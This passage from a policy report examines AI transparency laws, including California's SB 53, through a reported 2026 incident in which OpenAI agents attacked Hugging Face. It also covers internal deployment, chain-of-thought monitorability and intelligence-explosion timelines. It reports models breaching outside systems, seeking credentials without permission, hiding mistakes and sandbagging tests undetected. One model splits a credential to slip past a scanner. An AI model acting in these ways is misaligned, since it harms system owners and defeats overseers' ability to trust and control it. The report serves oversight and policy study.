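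The Medicare case is even less likely to qualify. However sensitive the government portal, SB 53 required a report of the break-in only if someone was injured, the damage was catastrophic or the agent deceived its developer. The law also does not require a developer to warn the victim. Any report would have gone to California, and the law does not authorize Cal OES to share reports with foreign governments.

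Snow did not say in that answer whether OpenAI had told Cal OES anything voluntarily. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with unnamed law enforcement and other government authorities. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

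The EU's rules cover some harms that SB 53 leaves out, including serious harm to property. It is uncertain how they apply here, because about 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A report to the EU's AI Office would be confidential, so the office could have received one without the public knowing.

### Would a stronger law have helped?

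Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack because it had several triggers for a report. Wiener was running for Congress and had an obvious interest in being proved right. Calvin told the site that the state could have started working on compulsory audits if SB 1047 had become law. An auditor might have asked why tests were continuing after an alarm, but a yearly audit could easily have missed events that happened between May and July.

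OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported on 24 August in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It would also strengthen developers' internal security. These changes would address a real weakness, but OpenAI's monitoring had already raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, and the company restarted its tests anyway. A duty to monitor would have done little without a duty to act on the results or tell somebody else about them.

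Arnold and Llerena propose a wider duty to report anything unexpected, signs of advanced ability in fields such as hacking, and failures of safety or security. The Hugging Face attack would meet all three tests, and so might the alarm of 27 June, two weeks earlier. Since a wide duty could overwhelm officials with minor cases, Arnold and Llerena would keep these reports short and require more demanding ones only for the most serious events. They also want officials to be able to investigate, because a company's first report may omit the most important details.

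### The investigations that followed

Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, "to little avail", according to Mission Local. The attorneys general of 15 states also pressed the company for information. California has gone furthest, with its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announcing an investigation in September and suing OpenAI on 16 November.

Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment and misleading the public about it. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and wants the court to impose civil penalties and make OpenAI change its practices. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that the state also alleges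 a public nuisance, and that Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" and said OpenAI had failed to provide detailed information about dozens of others. In July OpenAI had described "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's accounts, and said it had found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta and OpenAI could both be right if most of the 80 were minor or took place entirely inside OpenAI, but the public cannot tell how Bonta's office counted them.

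OpenAI can contest these allegations, but the state can use the lawsuit to seek internal messages and question employees under oath. METR agreed not to examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings, so the lawsuit may be the best chance to learn who decided to continue testing after the alarms of 27 June and 5 July, and what they knew at the time.

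## What can the public still not see?

The lawsuit against OpenAI may eventually reveal what the company knew during one summer, but much else will stay hidden. The law does not require companies to disclose some of this information, companies guard some of it as trade secrets, and the technology makes some of it hard for even the companies to interpret.

### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 does not count in-house use as deploying a model, so no transparency report is due until release. A company can use its best model for its own research for months before the public learns that the model exists. The only routine disclosure during that time is the confidential risk summary sent to Cal OES.

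Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, that the most capable systems would first be used inside the companies that build them, and that some might never be released. They argued that companies have a commercial reason to keep such systems to themselves. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, and a model that does part of their work helps the company build a better model. The leading company therefore pulls further ahead, and selling the model would share that advantage with rivals.

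Events since then support the first half of the warning better than the second. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Delaney and colleagues think these internal periods have become shorter, though companies often don't say how long they last. Anthropic decided not to sell Mythos Preview generally, but the reason it gave was the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, not competition.

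Six weeks can fall entirely between two quarterly summaries. A company that filed one on 23 February would owe the next on 23 May, more than six weeks after an announcement on 7 April, so Cal OES could have learned about the model from the press first.

Internal models can also be riskier than released ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that internal systems may be able to edit the company's code or launch training runs. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" in-house. The law does not define that word, and a model can go from experiment to everyday tool so gradually that there is no clear point when extensive use begins.

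The company also decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. If it assesses a model in January, then trains it a little further every day in February and connects it to more tools, each change may look immaterial, even though by March the model can do far more than the version the company assessed. Cal OES will eventually receive a summary, but not the test data behind it, and SB 53 provides no independent check. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American regulators keep inspectors on site.

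European rules may reach further. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to tell the AI Office how they use a model, including to develop or oversee other models. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places one on the market. Kwon and Casper think that running a model inside the company's own systems would usually count as doing so, but this reading is untested. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let American officials request code, training data and weights. But officials would first need to know about the developer, and the bill's ban on deploying models that break the rules would have little effect on a company that keeps its model to itself.

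OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is an unusually frank account of what can happen before the public finds out. It concerns an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. On 20 July it disclosed that during limited internal use the model had also worked round its security restrictions and posted material on a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sessions instead of single actions. It had restored limited access several weeks before it told the public about the failures and its response.

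The public therefore learned about the model's mathematics two months before learning about its behaviour. The account doesn't give the date of the pause, and SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to publish it. If the company also sent Cal OES a report, the public could not find out by requesting a copy.

This gap comes from how legislators defined deployment, so they could narrow it. In November, experts advising Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

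### Reports that only officials may read

Californians can normally request state documents under the Public Records Act, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, reports on internal use and reports from protected employees. The exemption has no end date. It also covers incident reports from members of the public, though SB 53 doesn't stop the sender from publishing a copy.

The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify such limits. The California Legislature did so in one sentence, saying that the information "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack while others could copy it, but a poor one for withholding the company's name and the date of the attack several years later, or for hiding whether a company has filed its internal-use summaries at all. Legislators have no clear way to get the summaries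 either.

From 2027, Cal OES must report each year to the legislature and the governor on incidents, and the attorney general must do the same on employees' disclosures. The law does not require either office to publish its report, but the exemption from public-records requests covers only the original reports, so the public should at least be able to request the yearly ones. The yearly reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They do not have to cover the internal-use summaries, so those have no regular route to the public, even in anonymous form.

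Anonymity will be difficult because the law covers so few companies. If only one developer reported an incident in a year, an informed reader might guess which one, so Cal OES has a reason to disclose very little. Its first report may also omit the best-known incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, because the agency decided that it fell below the reporting threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

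Developers can also redact the documents they publish, which lawmakers allowed partly to protect trade secrets. Readers can usually see that something is missing and roughly why, but they can't challenge the redaction. SB 53 requires the company to keep the full text for five years but gives no official a right to see it, so the attorney general would have to demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit. Illinois will let an outside auditor read the unredacted text.

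### Designs, data, weights and compute

Hibbard wanted AI designs to be open source, and Goertzel and Pitt thought openness was probably the better course. SB 53 requires a transparency report to list a model's languages and intended uses, but the report need not describe the model's design, reveal its weights or state how much computing power was used to train it. Companies keep these details private mainly for commercial reasons.

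The public may learn about a model's design from the press before the developer explains it, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. Days before the release, the technology publication The Information revealed that OpenAI had built part of the model in a way that could make its reasoning harder to read, according to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then promised to share more details later.

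Training data is slightly more visible. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data they used, and the EU requires a summary. A company can comply with both without releasing the data. The law firm Fisher Phillips, summarising the 2025 report by Newsom's working group, lists training data among the subjects on which developers were least open. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in its training material, a safety claim that outsiders can't assess without knowing what changed.

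Publishing a model's weights would let independent researchers run, alter and test the model without asking permission. This would come closest to the open access Hibbard had in mind, but it would be irreversible, and it would not make the model easy to understand, because the weights are an enormous list of unexplained numbers.

A compute total is a single number, and publishing it would not help anyone misuse a model. Rivals could learn from it how much the developer spent and how efficiently it trained the model. Those are commercial secrets, but which companies the laws cover depends on compute, and the public can't check a company's claim that it is below the threshold.

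### Projects outside the rules

Military projects are the largest deliberate exception. SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so a company need not discuss the dangers of such activity in its framework. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. A defence agency could therefore use a contract to forbid a developer to disclose something that SB 53 would otherwise require it to publish or report. This does not exempt the company's other models, but an outsider may not know that the contract exists. The EU's AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The public depends on people with security clearances to monitor these projects.

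The obstacles to enforcing state transparency laws against foreign developers are more practical than legal. SB 53 defines a frontier developer without regard to where the company is based, but California would struggle to collect a fine from one with no staff or property in the United States. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in that state. When KQED reviewed the public record in July, no Chinese developer had disclosed an escape by its models, though one could have happened without being disclosed.

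Some foreign models are more open than Astra in that anyone can download them. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that developers overseas had built many of the open models now in circulation and that "we don't fully understand how these models behave or what risks they pose". Downloading a model doesn't show people how its developer tested it or what happened while only the company was using it.

SB 53 also leaves out models below its compute threshold and, for most duties, companies with little revenue. A company that relied on investors instead of revenue and never released its model would not have to write a framework, send summaries to Cal OES or publish a transparency report. Delaney and colleagues note that some models may never be released to the public, citing the lab Safe Superintelligence.

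### Reasoning that is becoming harder to read

In principle, laws could force companies to disclose everything described so far. Legislating about a model is harder when its developer cannot fully see what the model is doing.

Many recent models solve problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reading them back before continuing. Because the steps are ordinary text, a person or another program can check them for signs that the model is cheating or planning something unauthorised. METR could work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely because the agents had written down their reasoning.

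Part of Astra uses a different design, which Kahn describes and which is known as a looped Transformer. One block of the network feeds its results back into itself several times before the model writes anything. These intermediate results are numbers that people cannot read. Studies have found that such models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, which makes the method attractive when customers complain about cost. Hidden reasoning also benefits the developer commercially by making it harder for a competitor to train a cheap copy on the model's outputs.

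Pachocki answered that OpenAI had limited its use of the method to keep Astra's reasoning readable, and that monitoring would probably become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several of the experts who objected worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting group, replied that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

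On the day it released Astra, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors when told to carry out sabotage. These results concern what the model writes, which fits Pachocki's view that architecture is not the main problem. According to Gizmodo, the company's system card describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, and Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring "fragile".

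The finding on underperformance matters most for the public. Developers decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold by testing it. If a model can hide an ability during a test, the developer may publish a wrong result. A ban on false statements would not help, because the developer would believe the result.

OpenAI stresses that it had told the model to evade monitoring in most of these tests, that it found no evidence of secret messages hidden in ordinary text, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flagging system relied on reading the model's reasoning, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning had become less revealing.

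This gap in what the public can see comes from the technology, although commercial pressure may widen it. No state law requires developers to keep a model's reasoning readable. A legislature could at least make them publish how well their monitors work, as OpenAI did.

### What secrecy protects

Some secrecy protects the public as well as the company. Anybody who obtains a model's weights can train away its safeguards and run it unsupervised, and the developer cannot recall the copy. A full account of how a model was tested for biological weapons knowledge might teach a reader how to build such a weapon. Delaney and colleagues argue that describing how a company guards against its own staff could help a malicious employee evade those protections, so they would send that part of a risk report only to regulators.

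*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model with harmful goals could use published details of safeguards to evade them. The long-running model that OpenAI paused used its knowledge of a safeguard in this way. When a security scanner blocked it for using a login credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces so that the scanner would not recognise it.

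The commercial reasons for secrecy are more mixed. Charnock and colleagues accept that a company has a legitimate interest in hiding where in its training process it uses AI, or that it has started a large new training run. They also list the risk that the public or regulators will object if they learn that a model works with little human oversight. That is a poor reason for secrecy, because disclosure is partly meant to let people object.

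Secrecy is hardest to justify for simple facts, such as whether a powerful internal model exists and whether it is helping to train its successor. Companies already publish some of these facts when it suits them. Anthropic released test results for Mythos Preview without offering the model for general sale, and reported that its staff were on average four times as productive when using it. These disclosures did not reveal how the model works, so a law could probably require similar ones from every large developer.

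### Letting some people see more

Under tiered access, regulators or auditors see information that the public does not. Stix and colleagues proposed a version called targeted transparency. Before using a highly advanced system internally, a company would write a system card and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They suggested that governments might offer access to energy and better security in return.

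Charnock and colleagues and Delaney and colleagues have since worked out which details could go to whom. The table combines their suggestions.

| Information about an internal model | What the public would see | What regulators or auditors would see |
|---|---|---|
| Its relation to released models | The same information, after a short delay | The information straight away |
| Scores on tests of AI research ability | Scores at each major update, or every 90 days if sooner | The same scores |
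| Computing power devoted to internal use | A rounded or relative figure | Exact figures where a summary is not enough |
| Its tasks and its independence | A general description | The specific processes it works on and how much people supervise it |
| Defences against malicious staff | Little or nothing | A confidential annex |

Trusted outsiders have already found problems that companies missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and discovered several new weaknesses. British and American government testers found ways around unreleased safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI, which helped the companies strengthen them. Both companies gave this access voluntarily.

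The arrangement works only if the auditors are independent and can act. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them, CalMatters reported. The governor's experts suggested licensing auditors, revoking the licences of those who lose their independence, and having officials assign auditors to companies. The auditors would give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency.

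None of this has legal force unless the legislature enacts it. Even then, the public would depend on what regulators could disclose. If an auditor found that an internal model was much more dangerous than the company's summary suggested, the state would know, but the public might not hear about it until officials took visible action.

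## Would observers have time to act if AI improved very quickly?

The transparency laws depend on officials having weeks or months to act after they learn that a company's internal model is dangerous. People who expect a hard takeoff, lasting only days or weeks, think disclosure would come too late to help.

### The objection

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with extending this argument and popularising the term "recursive self-improvement".

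In essays from 2008, Yudkowsky argued that once AI does the work of improving AI, progress should either die out or become extremely fast. It would die out if each discovery made the next one much harder to find, and the gains would compound if each discovery helped more than it hindered. Gradual progress would require the two effects to balance almost exactly, which he thought unlikely.

In their survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) describe three ways a sudden jump in AI capability could happen. Somebody might find a way to run AGIs on far less hardware, AGIs might use fast computers to design faster ones, or an AGI might become intelligent enough to improve its own software quickly. Even if the first AGI cost a great deal to develop, its owners could copy it cheaply and soon have many. AGIs that were indifferent to human survival would be dangerous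 even if they were not hostile.

The objection holds even if observers have perfect access. Suppose a system cannot do serious harm on Monday, but by Friday nobody can stop it. An inspector would find nothing alarming to report on Monday, and a report on Friday would be useless. This would happen even in an open-source project with thousands of readers, so the objection does not depend on developers being secretive or dishonest. Outsiders could still have studied the design before Monday, as Hibbard wanted, but any plan that relies on seeing the danger and then reacting would fail.

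### What Goertzel and Pitt hoped for

When Goertzel and Pitt argued for open development in 2012, they took seriously the possibility that an AGI that understands its own source code could go from human-level to vastly greater intelligence in "days or even minutes". They could not tell how realistic this was because nobody had experimented with such a process, and they thought comparisons with nuclear chain reactions were "more poetic than scientific". Unknown bottlenecks might slow the process down, or it might speed up in unforeseen ways.

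They wanted the early stages of self-improvement to happen slowly, with people closely involved. They wanted to do this by building AGIs with a strong motivation to consult people and other AGIs before changing themselves. They accepted that such an AGI would improve more slowly than it could alone.

They also hoped that a community of AGIs with similar ethics could correct a member that went wrong. But they conceded that such a community is "no protection" if one member undergoes a hard takeoff while its principles change, because the others would soon be too weak to stop it. A rogue member might have trouble seizing the others' resources, which could give them time to respond if the takeoff were slow enough. These observers would be AGIs, presumably much quicker than a state agency.

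The last suggestion in "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" is to develop AGI sooner, because the same ideas produce slower progress on older computers and tools, leaving more time for work on ethics. When the paper came out in 2012, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt saw no danger that practical work would outpace the theory. Developers now have much of the faster hardware that Goertzel and Pitt hoped to get ahead of.

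Companies also have a growing reason to take people out of the process. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's finding that its Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond, so without the wait a session would take about a fifth as long. A company measuring its work this way would count the consultation that Goertzel and Pitt wanted as delay.

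### Why a slow start can mislead

Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AI takeoff that begins slowly may later speed up, giving the example of a project in which people's share of the work falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

If people still do a share *h* of the work and machines do the rest almost instantly, the project runs 1/*h* times as fast as it would without automation.

| Share of work people still do | Speed compared with no automation |
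|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 74% | 1.35 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 1% | 100 |

Automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed. Cutting the human share from 50 per cent to 1 per cent then raises the speed another 50-fold. The ninety-nine-fold rise in speed that Sotala and Yampolskiy report for this second step is actually the increase in machine work per unit of human work, which goes from 1 to 99.

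Suppose people's share of the work fell by ten percentage points every year. After five years the project would run at twice its original speed, and an observer might conclude that automation helped only modestly. But it would run at five times its original speed after eight years and ten times after nine, even though people's share had fallen at a constant rate.

The formula gives an upper limit on the speedup. The last human tasks may be the hardest to automate, and some parts of research take time no matter who does them. If experiments that can't be sped up took a fifth of the original schedule, the project could run at most five times as fast.

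### How long a response takes

Before observers can stop something, someone has to detect, report and understand it, and then someone with authority has to decide what to do and do it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives a rough idea of how long this takes. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack to its own agents and told the public the next day. METR's independent account came 36 days later. California sued OpenAI 82 days after that, or 128 days in all.

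OpenAI moved much faster than the state. Within days of making the connection, it believed it had shut down the models mainly responsible. Officials would presumably also hurry if lives were in danger. But reporting took only one of the 128 days, so a shorter legal deadline for it would have saved almost no time. Most of the time went to understanding what had happened and deciding what to do, and the transparency laws set no deadline for either.

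Reports can take much longer when nobody outside the company has noticed a problem. In September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months in which its models had behaved in worrying ways, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. The incidents included models concealing mistakes and seeking credentials without permission.

How much a delay matters depends on how much AI improves in the meantime. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. If that holds for the length of task a model can complete, that length grows during a delay by a factor of 2 to the power of *m*/4, where *m* is the number of months of progress at today's pace. The table compares today's pace with one ten times faster, at which each calendar month brings ten months of progress.

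| Delay | Growth at today's pace | Progress during the delay at ten times the pace | Growth at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (incident reports in New York and Illinois) | 1.02-fold | 1 month | 1.2-fold |
| 15 days (incident reports in California) | 1.1-fold | 5 months | 2.4-fold |
| 3 months (default gap between internal-use summaries) | 1.7-fold | 30 months | about 180-fold |
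| 128 days (Hugging Face attack to lawsuit) | 2.1-fold | 42 months | roughly 1,500-fold |

At today's pace of AI progress, a three-month-old summary is out of date but still useful. If it described a model that could do one-hour tasks, the newest model might do tasks of an hour and forty minutes. At ten times the pace, the newest model might do 180-hour tasks, more than a month of full-time work, and officials would learn very little about it from the summary.

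If AI improved ten times as fast, a 72-hour deadline would still be adequate, a 15-day deadline would be of limited use, and quarterly summaries would be useless. The larger figures are only illustrations, because nobody has observed growth this fast and a model's danger does not rise in exact proportion to the length of the tasks it can complete.

### How fast AI research is speeding up

Anthropic publishes the best-known measure of how much AI research is already done by AI. It estimates that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Scripps News, Claude leads a task when it takes the work from a general instruction to a finished result, while a person mainly reviews and approves. The full scale has six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

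The increase is large, but it does not mean that research has sped up as much. If people had no part in the 26 per cent, the 1/*h* formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35. They still review that work, though AI also helps with much of the rest. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which is consistent with this calculation. Outsiders cannot easily check the figure, because the company designed the scale and used its own models to make the ratings.

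Newer evidence suggests a faster pace. In November, Pistillo and colleagues cited a METR report that internal AI systems were probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic has also announced that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

Pistillo and colleagues overstate one point in their summary, where they take the 26 per cent figure to mean that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment. Later in the report, they acknowledge that people still make the consequential decisions. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper from October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues likewise found that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its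 own successors.

#### Is progress feeding on itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out when AI progress would speed up without extra people or chips. They consider what happens when AI algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. Past discoveries may make the next ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient algorithms also produce more capable models, which help with research. If these effects together raise the rate of discovery by more than 1 per cent, progress accelerates by itself, and if they raise it by less, growth slows unless companies keep adding people or chips.

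Steady growth requires a total of exactly 1 per cent, which is Yudkowsky's narrow balance in another form. But Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that the total stays the same. It could exceed 1 per cent for a while, then fall because researchers run short of data or chips for experiments. Progress could therefore come in spurts instead of either fizzling or exploding.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, to estimate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and is rising. Over ten points, a 9 per cent gain per point would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at the 15 per cent threshold. The estimate is based on engineers' reports of how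 much AI helps them, and they call it a "back-of-the-envelope calculation".

They also say AI might improve very quickly at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can score each attempt, but more slowly at other economically valuable work. That would give society more time to act. A fast rise in research scores would then be a poor guide to how dangerous a model had become in other fields.

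#### What might happen after full automation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, go further and estimate how quickly progress could accelerate once AI does all AI research. The 22 contributors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They agree that the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration has not been reached but think newer systems are approaching it. They cite an earlier version of Cunningham's paper for this view, so it is not independent support for his estimate.

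Their calculation depends on whether a growing workforce of AI researchers can make up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. They call this balance *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Studies of three areas of AI research gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average of those results, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times faster than today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

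This is slower than a hard takeoff, but it would still confuse anyone relying on quarterly summaries. The next table applies the formula to a company that files a summary every three months after full automation.

| Months after full automation | Growth in software quality since the last summary | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6-fold | 1.2 times |
| 6 | 1.7-fold | 1.5 times |
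| 9 | 2.0-fold | 1.9 times |
| 12 | 2.5-fold | 2.7 times |
| 15 | 4.2-fold | 4.8 times |
| 18 | 35-fold | 19 times |

An official who read the first three summaries would see slightly faster growth than before. The fifth would look alarming, and about two months later, before the sixth arrived, the pace would reach ten times its original level. The last row is the least reliable because the formula gives an impossible result, infinite progress, at about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at extremes.

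The estimate of *r* is also very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible values extends well below 1, so progress might fade instead. Companies were also adding chips rapidly during the years the data cover, so some of the gains credited to better ideas may have come from the chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise *r*. Training runs can take three months or more, which might slow progress.

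In February 2026, Hyperdimensional's AI policy essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* gave an even wider range. In its cautious case, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months. In its most dramatic case, superintelligence arrives within a few months to a couple of years after automated research begins in earnest. The essay describes both as possible and something in between as most likely. California's transparency reports are due when a company releases a model, so even the cautious case could bring a new report from each company every month or two.

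### Can observers gain time?

The simplest reply to Yudkowsky is that a gradual takeoff gives warnings. Developers' agents broke into real systems in 2026 while people still directed most AI research, and governments are now debating how to respond. Chan and colleagues add that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, and that physical experiments and supply chains would still take time. AI could also help people do safety research and analyse their findings.

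A warning only helps if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after two alarms. Some responses are also too slow even after a clear warning. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

#### Deciding in advance

Governments could save the most time by making some decisions before an emergency. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, but they argue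 that it could not be done well without preparation.

Chan and colleagues' formula suggests how much an automatic trigger could help. Suppose a rule applies once the pace of progress has doubled, which happens about nine and a half months after full automation. If the rule takes effect at once, the company has to respond when progress is twice as fast as at the start. If officials learn of the doubling immediately but need 128 days to act, progress is about 3.6 times its starting pace by then. If they learn of it only from the next quarterly summary, it is nearly seven times its starting pace by the time they act. The exact numbers depend on a very uncertain model, but the order of the three results does not.

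The trigger needs a measurement that a company cannot easily manipulate, and the existing ones do not meet this standard. METR's estimate of a doubled rate applies to well-specified tasks, so a company could argue that it does not show a general doubling. A company that rates its own automation could also classify a borderline task as collaboration. Chan and colleagues say an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely, and warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

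The trigger must also lead to some action. In June, *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself* (Isidore, 2026) reported Jack Clark's complaint that he had a gas pedal but "I don't have a brake pedal". The California recommendations of 18 November, which are not yet law, would supply one by giving the state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News. Companies would also have to prepare verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models.

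Pausing one company would not stop the others. Goertzel argued in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* (2026) that Anthropic's idea of a verified pause assumes that powerful AI needs large training runs that outsiders can find. He is building a system meant to run on networks of ordinary computers, which would leave no large installation to watch if it worked. He has an obvious interest in this argument, and his system has yet to match the leading models, which do need large data centres. Even so, compute thresholds would go out of date sooner if research sped up, just when officials most need a warning.

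#### Watching all the time

Officials could also learn of changes without waiting for periodic reports. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for confidential disclosures about automated research every quarter and whenever something material changes. Under the second requirement, officials in the example above would have learned of the doubling more than two months earlier. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors inside companies, and Anthropic has said it will give outside evaluators access to its internal systems comparable to what its own risk teams have.

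An auditor working on site would still have an enormous amount to review. Anthropic runs about 30,000 research and engineering agents at any one time. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

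Continuous monitoring therefore means using AI to watch AI, which is already normal practice. Scripps News reports that Anthropic uses between 6 and 12 per cent of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the task. Unlike people, AI monitors can keep pace with the agents. But they could also share the agents' faults, and Goertzel and Pitt's warning about a community of AGIs applies if one model becomes far more capable than its monitors.

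Even perfect monitoring would shorten only the time needed to detect, report and perhaps understand a problem, and someone would still have to decide what to do. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments write emergency plans, rehearse them in war games and find safe ways to use AI in their own work. Triggers and monitors work best together, because triggers depend on current measurements and the officials watching those measurements need authority to act.

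### Reporting how much research AI does

All these replies depend on information that companies do not have to provide. Chan and colleagues found that existing laws either do not adequately cover the use of AI in research or do not specify what companies must measure. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of each new model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

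Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would most like companies to publish:

- how fast the efficiency of their algorithms is growing
- how they divide research spending among people, data, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers
- what share of technical advances AI produces

These would help outsiders estimate whether AI progress is speeding up further progress. A company could reasonably worry that publishing the first two would help its rivals, but it could give regulators exact figures and the public a rounded trend.

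Chan and colleagues ask for similar data and for information about control. Companies would report how they decide to use a new model for research, where AI influences high-stakes decisions, how people supervise it and what has gone wrong. The strictest duties would apply to companies whose AI is among the best at AI research or exceeds some threshold for that ability. This would avoid one weakness of the state laws, which decide whom to cover mainly by training compute and revenue.

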